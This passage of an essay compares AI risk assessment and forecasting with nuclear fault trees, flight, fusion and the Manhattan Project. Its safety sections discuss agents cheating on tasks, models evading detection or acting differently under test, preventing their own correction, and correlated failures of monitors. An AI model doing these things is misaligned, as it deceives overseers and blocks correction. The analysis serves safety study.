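or once in 100,000 years of operation. A common benchmark in the United States is no more than one core-damage event in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met it would have about one such event a century. The imaginary plant does ten times better.

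Now suppose that a flood or a faulty batch of parts disables both pumps together in 0.2% of cases. The frequency becomes

0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.002) = 0.00021 per year,

or about once in 4,800 years. The pumps are nearly as reliable as before, but the plant now fails the standard.

Early assessments of reactor safety were too optimistic. In January 1974, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission assured Congress that the chance of a serious meltdown was less than one in a million. A year later, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were using a candle to find air leaks when they set fire to the foam they were sealing the leaks with. The fire spread among the cables that controlled two reactors. Metal plates blocked access to the triggers of the fire suppression system, and nobody could remember the right emergency number.

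The method improved as engineers collected data on faults like these. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the industry took the method's lessons more seriously, and the rate of nuclear "events", most of them small failures, fell by more than a factor of four. The method still depends on engineers imagining what could go wrong. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake larger than experts had thought possible on that fault line cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators.

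The table sets out what a fault tree needs and how far AI can supply it.

| What the method needs | Nuclear plant | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A list of ways to fail | Long and mostly known, with gaps such as Fukushima | Known for chips and software; open-ended for a model's conduct |
| Failure rates for the parts | Decades of records on pumps, valves and switches | Records for chips; none for weights, which don't fail one by one |
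| Knowledge of shared causes | Partial, and improved after each accident | Poor; copies of one model share all its flaws |
| Failures that nobody is aiming for | Usually, apart from sabotage | Uncertain if the system can plan |

Unwanted behaviour in a neural network is hard to break down in this way because it can occur without any broken part. A network can do every multiplication correctly and still produce a deceptive answer. Engineers can draw a fault tree down to a box labelled "the model pursues the wrong goal", but they can't divide that event into smaller failures from which to calculate its probability.

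They can do more with the safeguards around a model. A second AI system may check its actions, a person may have to approve the important ones, and software can limit which files it can reach. Testers can measure how often each safeguard fails. But multiplying those rates would be misleading if the model acted only when all the safeguards were weak, or if the checker was a copy of the model it was checking. As with the two pumps, whether the failures are connected could matter far more than how often each occurs.

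### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies could agree on limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Its logarithm is the loss that appears in scaling laws. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), companies would not go past a first limit under his proposal until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone.

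OpenAI calculates the loss on private code that it keeps out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the right next token a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Models became far more capable over this seemingly small drop in loss.

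Like k, perplexity is a single number that developers can forecast before they build the full-sized system. But Fermi knew from physics what would happen when k reached 1 and rose slightly above it, whereas OpenAI learned what a model with a loss of 0.76 could do by building one. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68, but he has no theory for predicting which ones.

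Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable. He also gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which share a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from training after the stage that perplexity measures. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity alone would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

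Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one measure among several. He quotes a member of METR who thinks it is a much better basis for limits than computing power, since better methods now get more out of the same hardware. That seems fair, but Kaplan's example shows that perplexity isn't a governing quantity like k. In a pile of given materials, k determines how fast the reaction grows, but two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in ability. They could also differ in their goals, which perplexity was never meant to measure.

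### Measuring how often an AI agent cheats

Developers can also test an AI agent's behavior directly by giving it many tasks and counting how often it cheats, for example by passing off a generated picture as a render of a 3D model.

A test like this covers only the finished model, in the situations the testers chose. Nobody can calculate the rate from the weights, and an average over one set of tasks may not hold for another.

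Even a low rate is a lot for a system in constant use. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks, and that what it does on one task has no bearing on the next. The chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 tasks would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This figure can't be compared with the standard of one core-damage event in 10,000 reactor-years, because cheating on a task is usually a minor fault, more like a pump that fails to start. It belongs near the bottom of a fault tree, and we don't have the branches that might lead from there to a catastrophe or their probabilities.

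A low rate of cheating may mean that the model has learned not to cheat, or that it has learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that testers detect. Pump tests don't raise this problem. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to find out why the model acted as it did, or observe it when it had no reason to suspect a test.

### Safety without a guarantee

An anonymous reviewer suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review: Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI may be more persuasive as a case against proofs of safety. The reviewer notes that people build things they don't understand all the time, so complexity need not stop them from building an intelligent machine. But it may mean that nobody can ever formally guarantee how the machine will behave.

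The argument about control avoids the weakest step in the original argument, the claim that engineers need a predictive model of something before they can build it. Developers build neural networks without such a model, but they would need something like one to prove that a system will behave well in every situation it could meet.

The reviewer also overstates the lesson by describing it as the impossibility of alignment. A system can behave as its developers intend even if they can't prove it will. Nuclear regulators accept a low estimated risk, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves allow that manufacturers can rely on tests to show tyres are good enough. Yudkowsky doesn't ask for a mathematical guarantee either. He says aerospace engineers never get one, because conditions in space differ from those in any test.

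Without a proof, developers must rely on tests and on whatever they understand of how the system works. Tyre makers can rely on tests because a tyre can't tell a test track from a road, and because they can improve the next tyre if one bursts. An AI system that could recognise tests might behave differently during them, and one powerful enough to prevent its own correction could stop developers from fixing it after a failure.

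## When does an analogy between two technologies support a conclusion?

Anyone who reasons from tyres, space probes or reactors to AI is arguing by analogy. They start with a familiar case, the source, that is like an unfamiliar one, the target, in some known respects. They then infer that the target probably shares a further feature of the source. Easwaran, in a review of the philosopher Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that such arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people typically use them on subjects they don't yet understand well enough for anything better.

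### Similarities, differences and unknowns

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) sets out Reid's argument in a layout that Mary Hesse introduced in 1966, with one column for the source, another for the target, and matching features side by side.

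The *positive analogy* consists of the features both cases share, and the *negative analogy* consists of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that nobody has yet been able to check in the target. These terms go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. For Reid, life belonged to the neutral analogy, and he used the positive analogy to argue that the target might have it too.

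Counting similarities doesn't show how strong an argument from analogy is. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. In both cases, for instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally linked, in the source, to the feature being inferred. By this standard, sunlight is one of the best items on Reid's list, because most life on Earth depends on it. She also ruled out analogies in which the two cases differ in some essential way. Physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid, and Hesse thought the comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

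Bartha finds both rules slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link, but the similarities were enough to justify an experiment. Whether a difference is essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn.

### Relations count for more than appearances

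The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) explains in *Structure-Mapping* why some similarities matter more than others, using the example of a battery and a reservoir. Both store energy and release it to power something else. The analogy doesn't depend on whether both are cylindrical.

Gentner argues that a good analogy carries over relations, especially relations that depend on one another. When physicists compared the atom to the solar system, they meant that electrons revolve around a nucleus, not that the nucleus shares the sun's color. The sun is heavier and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over, because it is part of a connected system of relations that includes attraction, distance and motion. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations *systematicity*.

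A nuclear plant and a data centre are both huge, guarded buildings full of cables and cooling equipment, but we can learn little from that about how hard either is to build. We can learn more from the fact that one failure can stop the whole system in both.

People often miss useful analogies that don't look similar on the surface. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a study in which participants had to think of a persuasive analogy for a scenario. Each scenario had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film as their analogy, compared with 30% when it did not.

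But a closer resemblance can weaken an analogy if the shared feature makes the conclusion less likely. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today, so it resembles Antarctica more than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. Cold makes life harder, though, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

### Bartha's test

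Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposes that a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that can be generalised. In practice this means asking two questions:

- In the source, what connects the known similarities to the feature being inferred?
- Is there any critical difference that would break this connection in the target?

His example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area? A box differs from a rectangle in many ways, so it helps to look at why the result holds for rectangles. Fixing the perimeter fixes the sum of the length and width, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

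A box with sides a, b and c has three different faces, with areas ab, bc and ca. If the surface area is fixed, these three areas also have a fixed sum. Their product is

ab × bc × ca = (abc)²,

which is the square of the volume, and it is largest when the three areas are equal. The connection carries over, so the cube does have the largest volume.

An analogy between two technologies can often show only that an idea is worth investigating, not that it is probably true.

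### "A mind has more interacting parts, so it will be slower and costlier"

People often argue that a mind will take longer and cost more to build than a plant because it has more interacting parts, and plants with many interacting parts are slow and costly to build.

The source of the analogy is a commercial nuclear plant, and the target is a mind, which here means a very large neural network, since that is what the leading developers are trying to build.

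| Feature | Nuclear plant | Neural network | Type of analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting parts | Very many | Billions of weights | Positive |
| How each part gets its final form | People design, install and inspect it | A training program adjusts it | Negative |
| Correcting a mistake | New drawings, rework and another inspection | Often a return to a saved copy | Negative |
| Problems that appear only at full scale | Some, such as xenon at Hanford | Unknown how many remain | Neutral |
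| Slow and costly to build | Yes | The conclusion to be inferred | Neutral |

The argument needs more support because it assumes that the number of interacting parts is what makes nuclear plants slow and costly to build. That number can't explain why two plants of the same type and size can differ widely in cost. And in the model by McNerney and colleagues, the long-run rate of improvement depends on how connected the parts are rather than how many there are.

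It is also unclear what counts as a part, so saying that one technology has "more interacting parts" than another means little until someone chooses the unit. McNerney and colleagues show a map of a car's brake system with 13 components, and note that a machine's measured complexity will generally depend on whether the map shows whole systems or individual parts. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parts if each weight counts as one, but 126 if each layer does.

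A better version of the premise is that a project is slow and costly when people have to design, install and check many parts that affect one another, and each correction takes a long time. This fits nuclear plants well, since rework is a large part of their cost overruns.

The repaired argument passes on Bartha's first question but fails on the second. Training adjusts a neural network's weights together, so nobody has to design or install them one at a time. This difference is critical because it removes the cause of the delay. Neural networks also differ from nuclear plants in containing no uranium, but that doesn't affect the argument.

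Part of the argument would hold if some of the work of building a mind had to be done piece by piece. Chip factories and power stations already have to be built this way. An AI's skills might too, if there were a long list of them and each needed its own practice tasks and checks, as Robin Hanson's view of intelligence roughly suggests. But the evidence would then have to come from AI development, and the nuclear plant would only illustrate it.

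### "Aeroplanes did not need feathers, so AI does not need the brain's details"

This analogy uses birds and aeroplanes (the source) to draw a conclusion about brains and AI systems (the target). Aeroplanes don't need feathers because a wing produces lift by the way it moves air, and cloth stretched over a frame can move air that way too. The two are clearly connected by a general principle, that a machine can leave out a detail of the evolved original if something else does the same job.

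Whether the analogy with aeroplanes carries over to AI depends on which feature of the brain is in question. Language models can write software without copying the chemistry of nerve cells. But someone who thinks AI will need the brain's ability to learn from little data is claiming that nothing else will do the job, at least for a long time. Pointing out that aeroplanes have no feathers doesn't answer this claim, because the ability might be as necessary to AI as wings are to aeroplanes.

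Inventors of aeroplanes kept some features of birds, such as wings. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting their wing tips, and the Wrights' aeroplane also used this method of control. Neural networks likewise keep a rough version of one feature of the brain, cells joined by connections of different strengths.

The analogy supports the weaker conclusion that AI doesn't necessarily need a detail just because the brain has it. That is enough for Kokotajlo's reply to people who list the brain's mysterious features. To conclude that AI needs none of the brain's details, someone would have to show, for each one that matters, that a machine can work without it.

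The answer also depends on what the machine is for. An aeroplane can't land on a twig or find its own food, but it counts as a success because people wanted transport. An AI system could similarly be very useful even if it can't do some things that a brain does easily.

### Brooks's aeroplanes and rockets

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses flight to argue that human-level AI is a long way off. He compares early AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the first engine light and powerful enough for an aeroplane. He expects deep learning to transform the world as aviation did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improvement to aeroplanes will make possible. Rockets work on different principles, and in his analogy the AI equivalent has yet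 to be invented. He offers this as a more detailed version of an older joke that building longer and longer ladders won't get us to the Moon.

Brooks says that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. Judged by Bartha's first question, the analogy is incomplete. Aeroplanes can't reach the Moon because their wings and engines need air, but Brooks doesn't name anything deep learning needs that will run out before it reaches human-level intelligence.

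Brooks explains why nobody can say how long human-level AI will take. If Earth were twice as wide and just as dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody knew enough about chemistry and gravity to tell whether such rockets could reach the Moon. Brooks thinks researchers know as little about what human-level intelligence requires. But then it is hard to see how he can be so sure that current methods won't achieve it.

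A reader replied in the comments that the space between Earth and the Moon is empty, while there is a lot of interesting technology between today's AI and human-level AI. The reader suggested an analogy to the synthesis of organic molecules instead. Chemists learned to make more and more complex pieces of living matter, which people had once thought required a special vital force. This analogy describes progress since then better, because AI systems have become useful for one kind of work after another, but it doesn't show that the same methods will lead to human-level AI.

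### The Manhattan Project

Martin and Halina looked at another popular comparison around 2019, when several people were calling for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The implied argument is that concentrated effort and almost unlimited money produced an atomic bomb in three years, so they could produce AGI too. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, list five differences:

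- Physicists had worked out the main principles before the project began, but nobody knows the principles behind intelligence.
- The project had a clear technical goal, and everyone knew after the first test that it had succeeded. Researchers don't agree on how to recognise AGI.
- Many of the world's leading physicists had fled to the United States, where the government could put them to work on one goal. AI experts are spread across competing companies.
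- The project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in today's money, and no AI project had funding on that scale.
- The scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first.

The first two matter most because they explain why the spending worked. Engineers knew what they had to do, such as separating uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238, and could spend $2 billion on it. Money is less certain to help when nobody knows which problems to solve.

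The point about funding is out of date. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reports that Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, though not all of it is for AI. The missing principles have also held AI back less than Martin and Halina's argument suggests, because training can produce abilities that nobody knows how to design.

Martin and Halina accept one similarity. The scientists who built the bomb didn't get to decide how it was used. In the Franck Report, a group of physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use it as a weapon and warned of an arms race, but the government used it on two cities. AI researchers may have as little influence over governments that want AI for military power. None of the five differences weakens this argument much, because it depends on who holds political power, not on how well anyone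 understands the science. So the comparison can be poor evidence about how quickly money will produce AGI but better evidence about who will decide how to use it.

Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid, though they admit the comparison is less exciting. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, people disagreed about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

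### Which past cases should a forecaster use?

A forecaster can also compare a project with a group of past cases. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team designing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. When he asked each member how long the team would take to prepare its proposal, the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of such work about similar teams. The colleague said that about 40% had given up and the others had all taken at least seven years, and the project ended up taking eight years.

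This worked because the colleague knew many similar cases, and it was obvious which ones to use. Often the choice isn't obvious. As Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), an event can belong to many classes, and its probability can change depending on which one a forecaster chooses.

An attempt to build AGI belongs to at least three classes, and people often put the brain it is meant to match in a fourth:

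- As a megaproject, it will probably be late and over budget. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, whom Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, quote, think that large investments completed on time and within budget are probably the exception.
- As software, it could improve within months, since developers can test changes quickly and copy the result at almost no cost.
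- As an invention, it could take almost any length of time. The first fission reactor took four years, and fusion plants have taken decades so far.
- As an evolved organ, it would take hundreds of millions of years.

A narrower class of past projects may resemble the new project more closely, but it will contain fewer cases. As an invented example, suppose 20% of billion-dollar projects and 60% of software projects finish on time. Neither figure is the chance that a billion-dollar software project will finish on time. If the records contain only four such projects and one finished on time, the estimate is 25%, but it would have been 50% if one more had. There are no completed AGI projects to compare with, unless one accepts the claim that generally intelligent AI already exists.

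Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for people who define probability as the frequency of an event within a class. Hájek argues that other definitions face versions of it too, including the definition of probability as a personal degree of belief. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem just by calling her estimate a personal judgement.

Bartha's test suggests a partial solution, which is to choose cases that share whatever causes the outcome. That may mean comparing different parts of a project with different cases. Large construction projects are a sensible guide to how long a data centre will take to build, and earlier software is a better guide to how quickly developers can test a new training method. Forecasters can't use either to work out how many new ideas are still missing.

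### An experiment with structured analogies

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) tested whether people forecast better when they use analogies systematically. They suspected that people usually find one analogy that supports their forecast and then stop looking. For example, American officials approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

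In the experiment, experts read short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over water. Each came with three to six possible outcomes. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar cases as they could and described how each resembled and differed from the conflict. They rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10 and matched its result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers took the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast. One expert compared the takeover with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3), so the forecast was the outcome matched to the bank takeover.

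| Method | Average share of correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, where the expert had at least two and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), the published version, reports the same figures for the experts. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. If the method made no difference, an advantage this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

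The number of analogies mattered more than the expert's years of experience. Forecasts were 38% accurate when the expert thought of one similar case and 56% accurate with two or more. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. In 22 cases, experts made forecasts that contradicted their own analogies. Of these forecasts, 25% were correct, while the researchers' rule would have got 45% right. These results are a reason to be wary of arguments about AI that rely on a single comparison, such as one with fusion or flight.

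However, the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict. Green and Armstrong also didn't assign experts to the methods at random, and fewer people completed the more demanding questionnaire, so those who did may have been more careful or better informed. More than half of all the forecasts made with structured analogies were wrong.

Later tests also favour the method, but the improvement may be smaller. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, found that it improved accuracy by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgement. Litsiou and colleagues asked 55 people with some expertise to forecast the results of a disguised European space mission. A simplified version of the method beat unaided judgement, and did better still when people pooled their analogies in groups, although collaboration hadn't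 helped in the original experiment. The study covered only one project, which cost £250 million to £300 million, well below the paper's billion-dollar threshold for a megaproject.

All of these forecasts were about events for which experts could find past cases with known results. Such cases are much harder to find for a technology that nobody has built.

The method's results also depend on how the target is described. Green and Armstrong later used it to study what they called the "global warming alarm movement". The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed" in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (Gelman, 2013). The study's instructions were to look for analogies to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". A search for past alarms will find different cases from a search for past changes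 in the climate. Similarly, people asked for analogies to "AI hype" will probably list different cases from people asked for analogies to "a machine that can do scientific research".

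## How well have comparisons with past technologies predicted progress in AI?

Green and Armstrong could score their experts' forecasts because every conflict in the experiment had already ended. Forecasts of AGI are harder to score while people disagree about whether it has arrived. But several comparisons with older technologies implied a date, or the order in which two technologies would arrive, and there is now enough evidence to judge how accurate they have been so far.

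### Flight and the power of engines

Kokotajlo imagines two people, Shorty and Longs, arguing about flight in the late 1800s. Shorty says that flying machines depend on the power and weight of engines, so once engines produce more power per kilogram than birds' muscles, inventors should need only a few years to work out the details. Longs replies that nobody knows what flight depends on, since nobody can explain how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing.

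In the modern version, Shorty makes the same argument about neural networks, saying that once developers can train one as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, human-level AI should follow within a few years.

Kokotajlo calls these quantities *key variables*. He doesn't define the term, but he seems to mean measurable quantities that largely decide when a problem becomes solvable. For flight, the variable is power relative to weight, because a heavier engine needs more lift and producing lift takes power. If engines were 100 times as powerful for their weight, he says, even a crude craft with a rotor at each end could fly, and nobody would need the Wright brothers' insights. A better engine increases the number of designs that would work, which makes it easier to find one, although some designs, such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, would still fail.

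Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable before he had any data. He then looked up the Wright Flyer's engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. By commonly quoted figures, the engine produced about 12 horsepower (9,000 watts) and weighed about 80 kilograms, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for other engines of the period. The ratio improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, though insight and experiment determined who invented it.

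Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines, most of the steam engine figures include the weight of a whole locomotive, and the figure for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo doubts that any of this matters much, because doubling or halving the figure for birds would leave the graph looking about the same.

A bigger problem is that Kokotajlo chose flight knowing how it ended. Gliders and knowledge of how wings behave were also improving in the same decades, and a graph of engines can't show how much each contributed. Bird muscle also wasn't the only possible threshold. Human muscle produces about a tenth as much power per kilogram at its peak, so a forecaster who chose that as the threshold would have expected flight earlier. Kokotajlo deserves some credit for naming both the variable and the threshold before he saw the graph, but flight is still a single case. He calls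 it weak evidence and says he would like to see a survey of other attempts to build something that biology had already produced. If flight were typical, he would count that as strong evidence that powerful AI is near.

### Fermi's ten percent and Wright's fifty years

People also use the history of technology to argue that experts' doubts about AI are no reason to relax. The philosopher Toby Ord does so in his book *The Precipice*, and Yudkowsky does so in an essay on whether AGI will give any warning before it arrives. Both tell the same three stories:

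- In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". By Ord's account, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning.
- In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". In December 1942 he was running one in Chicago.
- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew in 1903.

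*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply on LessWrong, agrees with Ord that experts can be badly wrong but questions whether these stories show it. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard so much that he looked for a way to prove it wrong, so the forecast helped cause its own failure. When asked what he meant by a remote possibility, Fermi said "ten percent". A forecaster who gives ten different things a 10% chance should expect about one of them to happen, so one such event doesn't prove that Fermi misjudged the odds.

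The only evidence for Wright's forecast is a speech he gave in 1908, after he had become famous for flying. He may have invented or misremembered the story, or made the original remark in a moment of frustration. Even if he meant it, he said it once, in private, during years of work on the problem.

Some commenters thought this reply was too generous to the experts. One argued that an expert whose dismissal prompts the discovery shows very well how unpredictable technology is. Another pointed out that Fermi, who put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, still thought it was probably impossible less than four years before he produced one. The same commenter said a correct forecast that misleads everyone who hears it is little better in practice than a wrong one. That seems right, because a government deciding whether to prepare would have heard "remote possibility" and not the number. Fermi's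 uncertainty shrank quickly once he had trial piles to measure.

The reply also questions how Ord and Yudkowsky chose these stories. Suppose experts have made 1,000 forecasts that some technology was impossible or far away. If 99% of them were right, there would be ten failures, and if only 1% were right, there would be 990. A writer looking for three or four striking failures would find them either way, so finding them is almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong. The stories do prove that such failures happen, which is enough to support Ord's advice not to bet our lives on an expert's denial.

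Yudkowsky also takes fission to show that most people will have no warning, since most of the world learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima. The reply is that the bomb was a secret military project in wartime. Nobody told Harry Truman about it while he was vice president, and most of the people working on it didn't know what it was for. AI companies have been much more open, though they have become less so. OpenAI, for example, disproved Erdős's conjecture with a model it had not released.

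### The race between AGI and fusion

*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* makes a prediction that is easier to check. It says that fusion should arrive before AGI, for three reasons. Physicists fully understand the laws of fusion, while nobody agrees on the rules that decide whether an AI system will work. Scientists agree that the leading fusion design, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber called a tokamak, will work, while most experts think that existing AI designs will fall short however large they become. And governments have given tens of billions of dollars to ITER, an international tokamak project in France, while the largest AI projects cost tens of millions. The post also gives fusion less than an even chance of producing more energy than it consumes by 2035, ITER's target at the time, so it expects AGI to take even longer.

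Several readers disputed the facts. One said there is no consensus that tokamaks will supply practically useful energy. The post's author guessed in reply that about 99% of people who have studied fusion think a tokamak could release more energy than it consumes, but that is a weaker claim than the one the reader disputed. The same reader also said the cost of building ITER should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on chips over the same number of years, not with the cost of training one model.

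Another reader suggested looking at past forecasts. Fusion has usually proved harder than researchers expected, while AI had recently been moving faster than experts predicted. Someone replied that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century.

A different objection is that feasible projects often don't happen. During the Second World War, Hitler planned a European railway with tracks three metres apart, about twice the standard width. Nobody built it, even though it needed no dramatic new technology. By contrast, few people planned for smartphones, which are now widespread.

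The inference also has a logical gap. One commenter noted that the known laws of fusion let physicists rule out many approaches and estimate how hard the rest will be. That makes a forecast more precise, but the forecast may be that fusion is very hard. Even with fission, knowing the physics doesn't make a power plant quick to build. Not knowing what AGI requires makes a forecast less certain in both directions, so AGI could be much closer than fusion or much further away.

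In late 2026, no fusion plant sells electricity. In December 2022, a fuel pellet at the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, released 3.15 megajoules of energy after absorbing 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment used roughly 100 times as much energy as the fusion released. In 2024 ITER's managers postponed full operation with fusion fuel from 2035 to 2039.

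AI has progressed much further. Models complete many paid freelance projects and have solved famous problems in mathematics, and Mollick calls one of them "almost" AGI. The post's doubts about ITER's schedule were justified, but its ranking looks wrong. Its premise about money has proved especially wrong, since Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year. Its premise about existing designs has proved nearly as wrong, since today's leading models are still based on the Transformer of 2017, and making them larger and training them longer has improved them greatly.

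### From the brain's computation to a date

Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy made the most elaborate attempt to forecast AI by comparing it with something that already exists. In 2020 she tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a *transformative* model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Announcing the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

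Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. There are several ways to count that computation, such as what a single brain does while a person grows up, or what every nervous system has done since neurons first evolved. She also considered how much computation it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. That depends on how long it takes to get feedback on the network's performance. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that runs a company.

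She gave each method a weight according to how plausible she found it. The table uses figures from a summary published by Epoch AI.

| What the computation is compared with | Typical number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Training a network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
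| Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

To convert the number of operations required into dates, Cotra projected that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025.

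A simplified version of the calculation gives nearly the same answer as her full model. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The most heavily weighted row in the table calls for 3 × 10³⁴, which is 300 billion times as many, or about 38 doublings. If algorithms improve twofold every two and a half years, the three trends together supply

1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year.

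At that rate, 38 doublings take about 29 years, ending in 2049. Cotra's full model, which limits growth and uses wide ranges for every figure, gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. She rounded this to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at about 8%.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky attacks the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue between himself and imaginary versions of several forecasters. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but know very little about the other two. The brain doesn't help them estimate these, because evolution and engineers use computation in such different ways.

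To show what is wrong with comparing brains and AGI by computation, Yudkowsky compares them by energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see the mistake because they know a brain gets its energy from food and a chip from a socket. He thinks the comparison by computation would look just as silly to anyone who knew how brains and AGI each use computation.

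Yudkowsky adds that people have been making such forecasts for decades. By his account, the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated in 1988 that a brain performs 10 trillion operations a second, expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010, and predicted strong AI for the same date. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky also cites a joke rule, which he credits to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 estimate of 2050 fits the rule exactly. Yudkowsky includes his own failed prediction from 1999 that self-improving AI would most likely transform the world in 2020.

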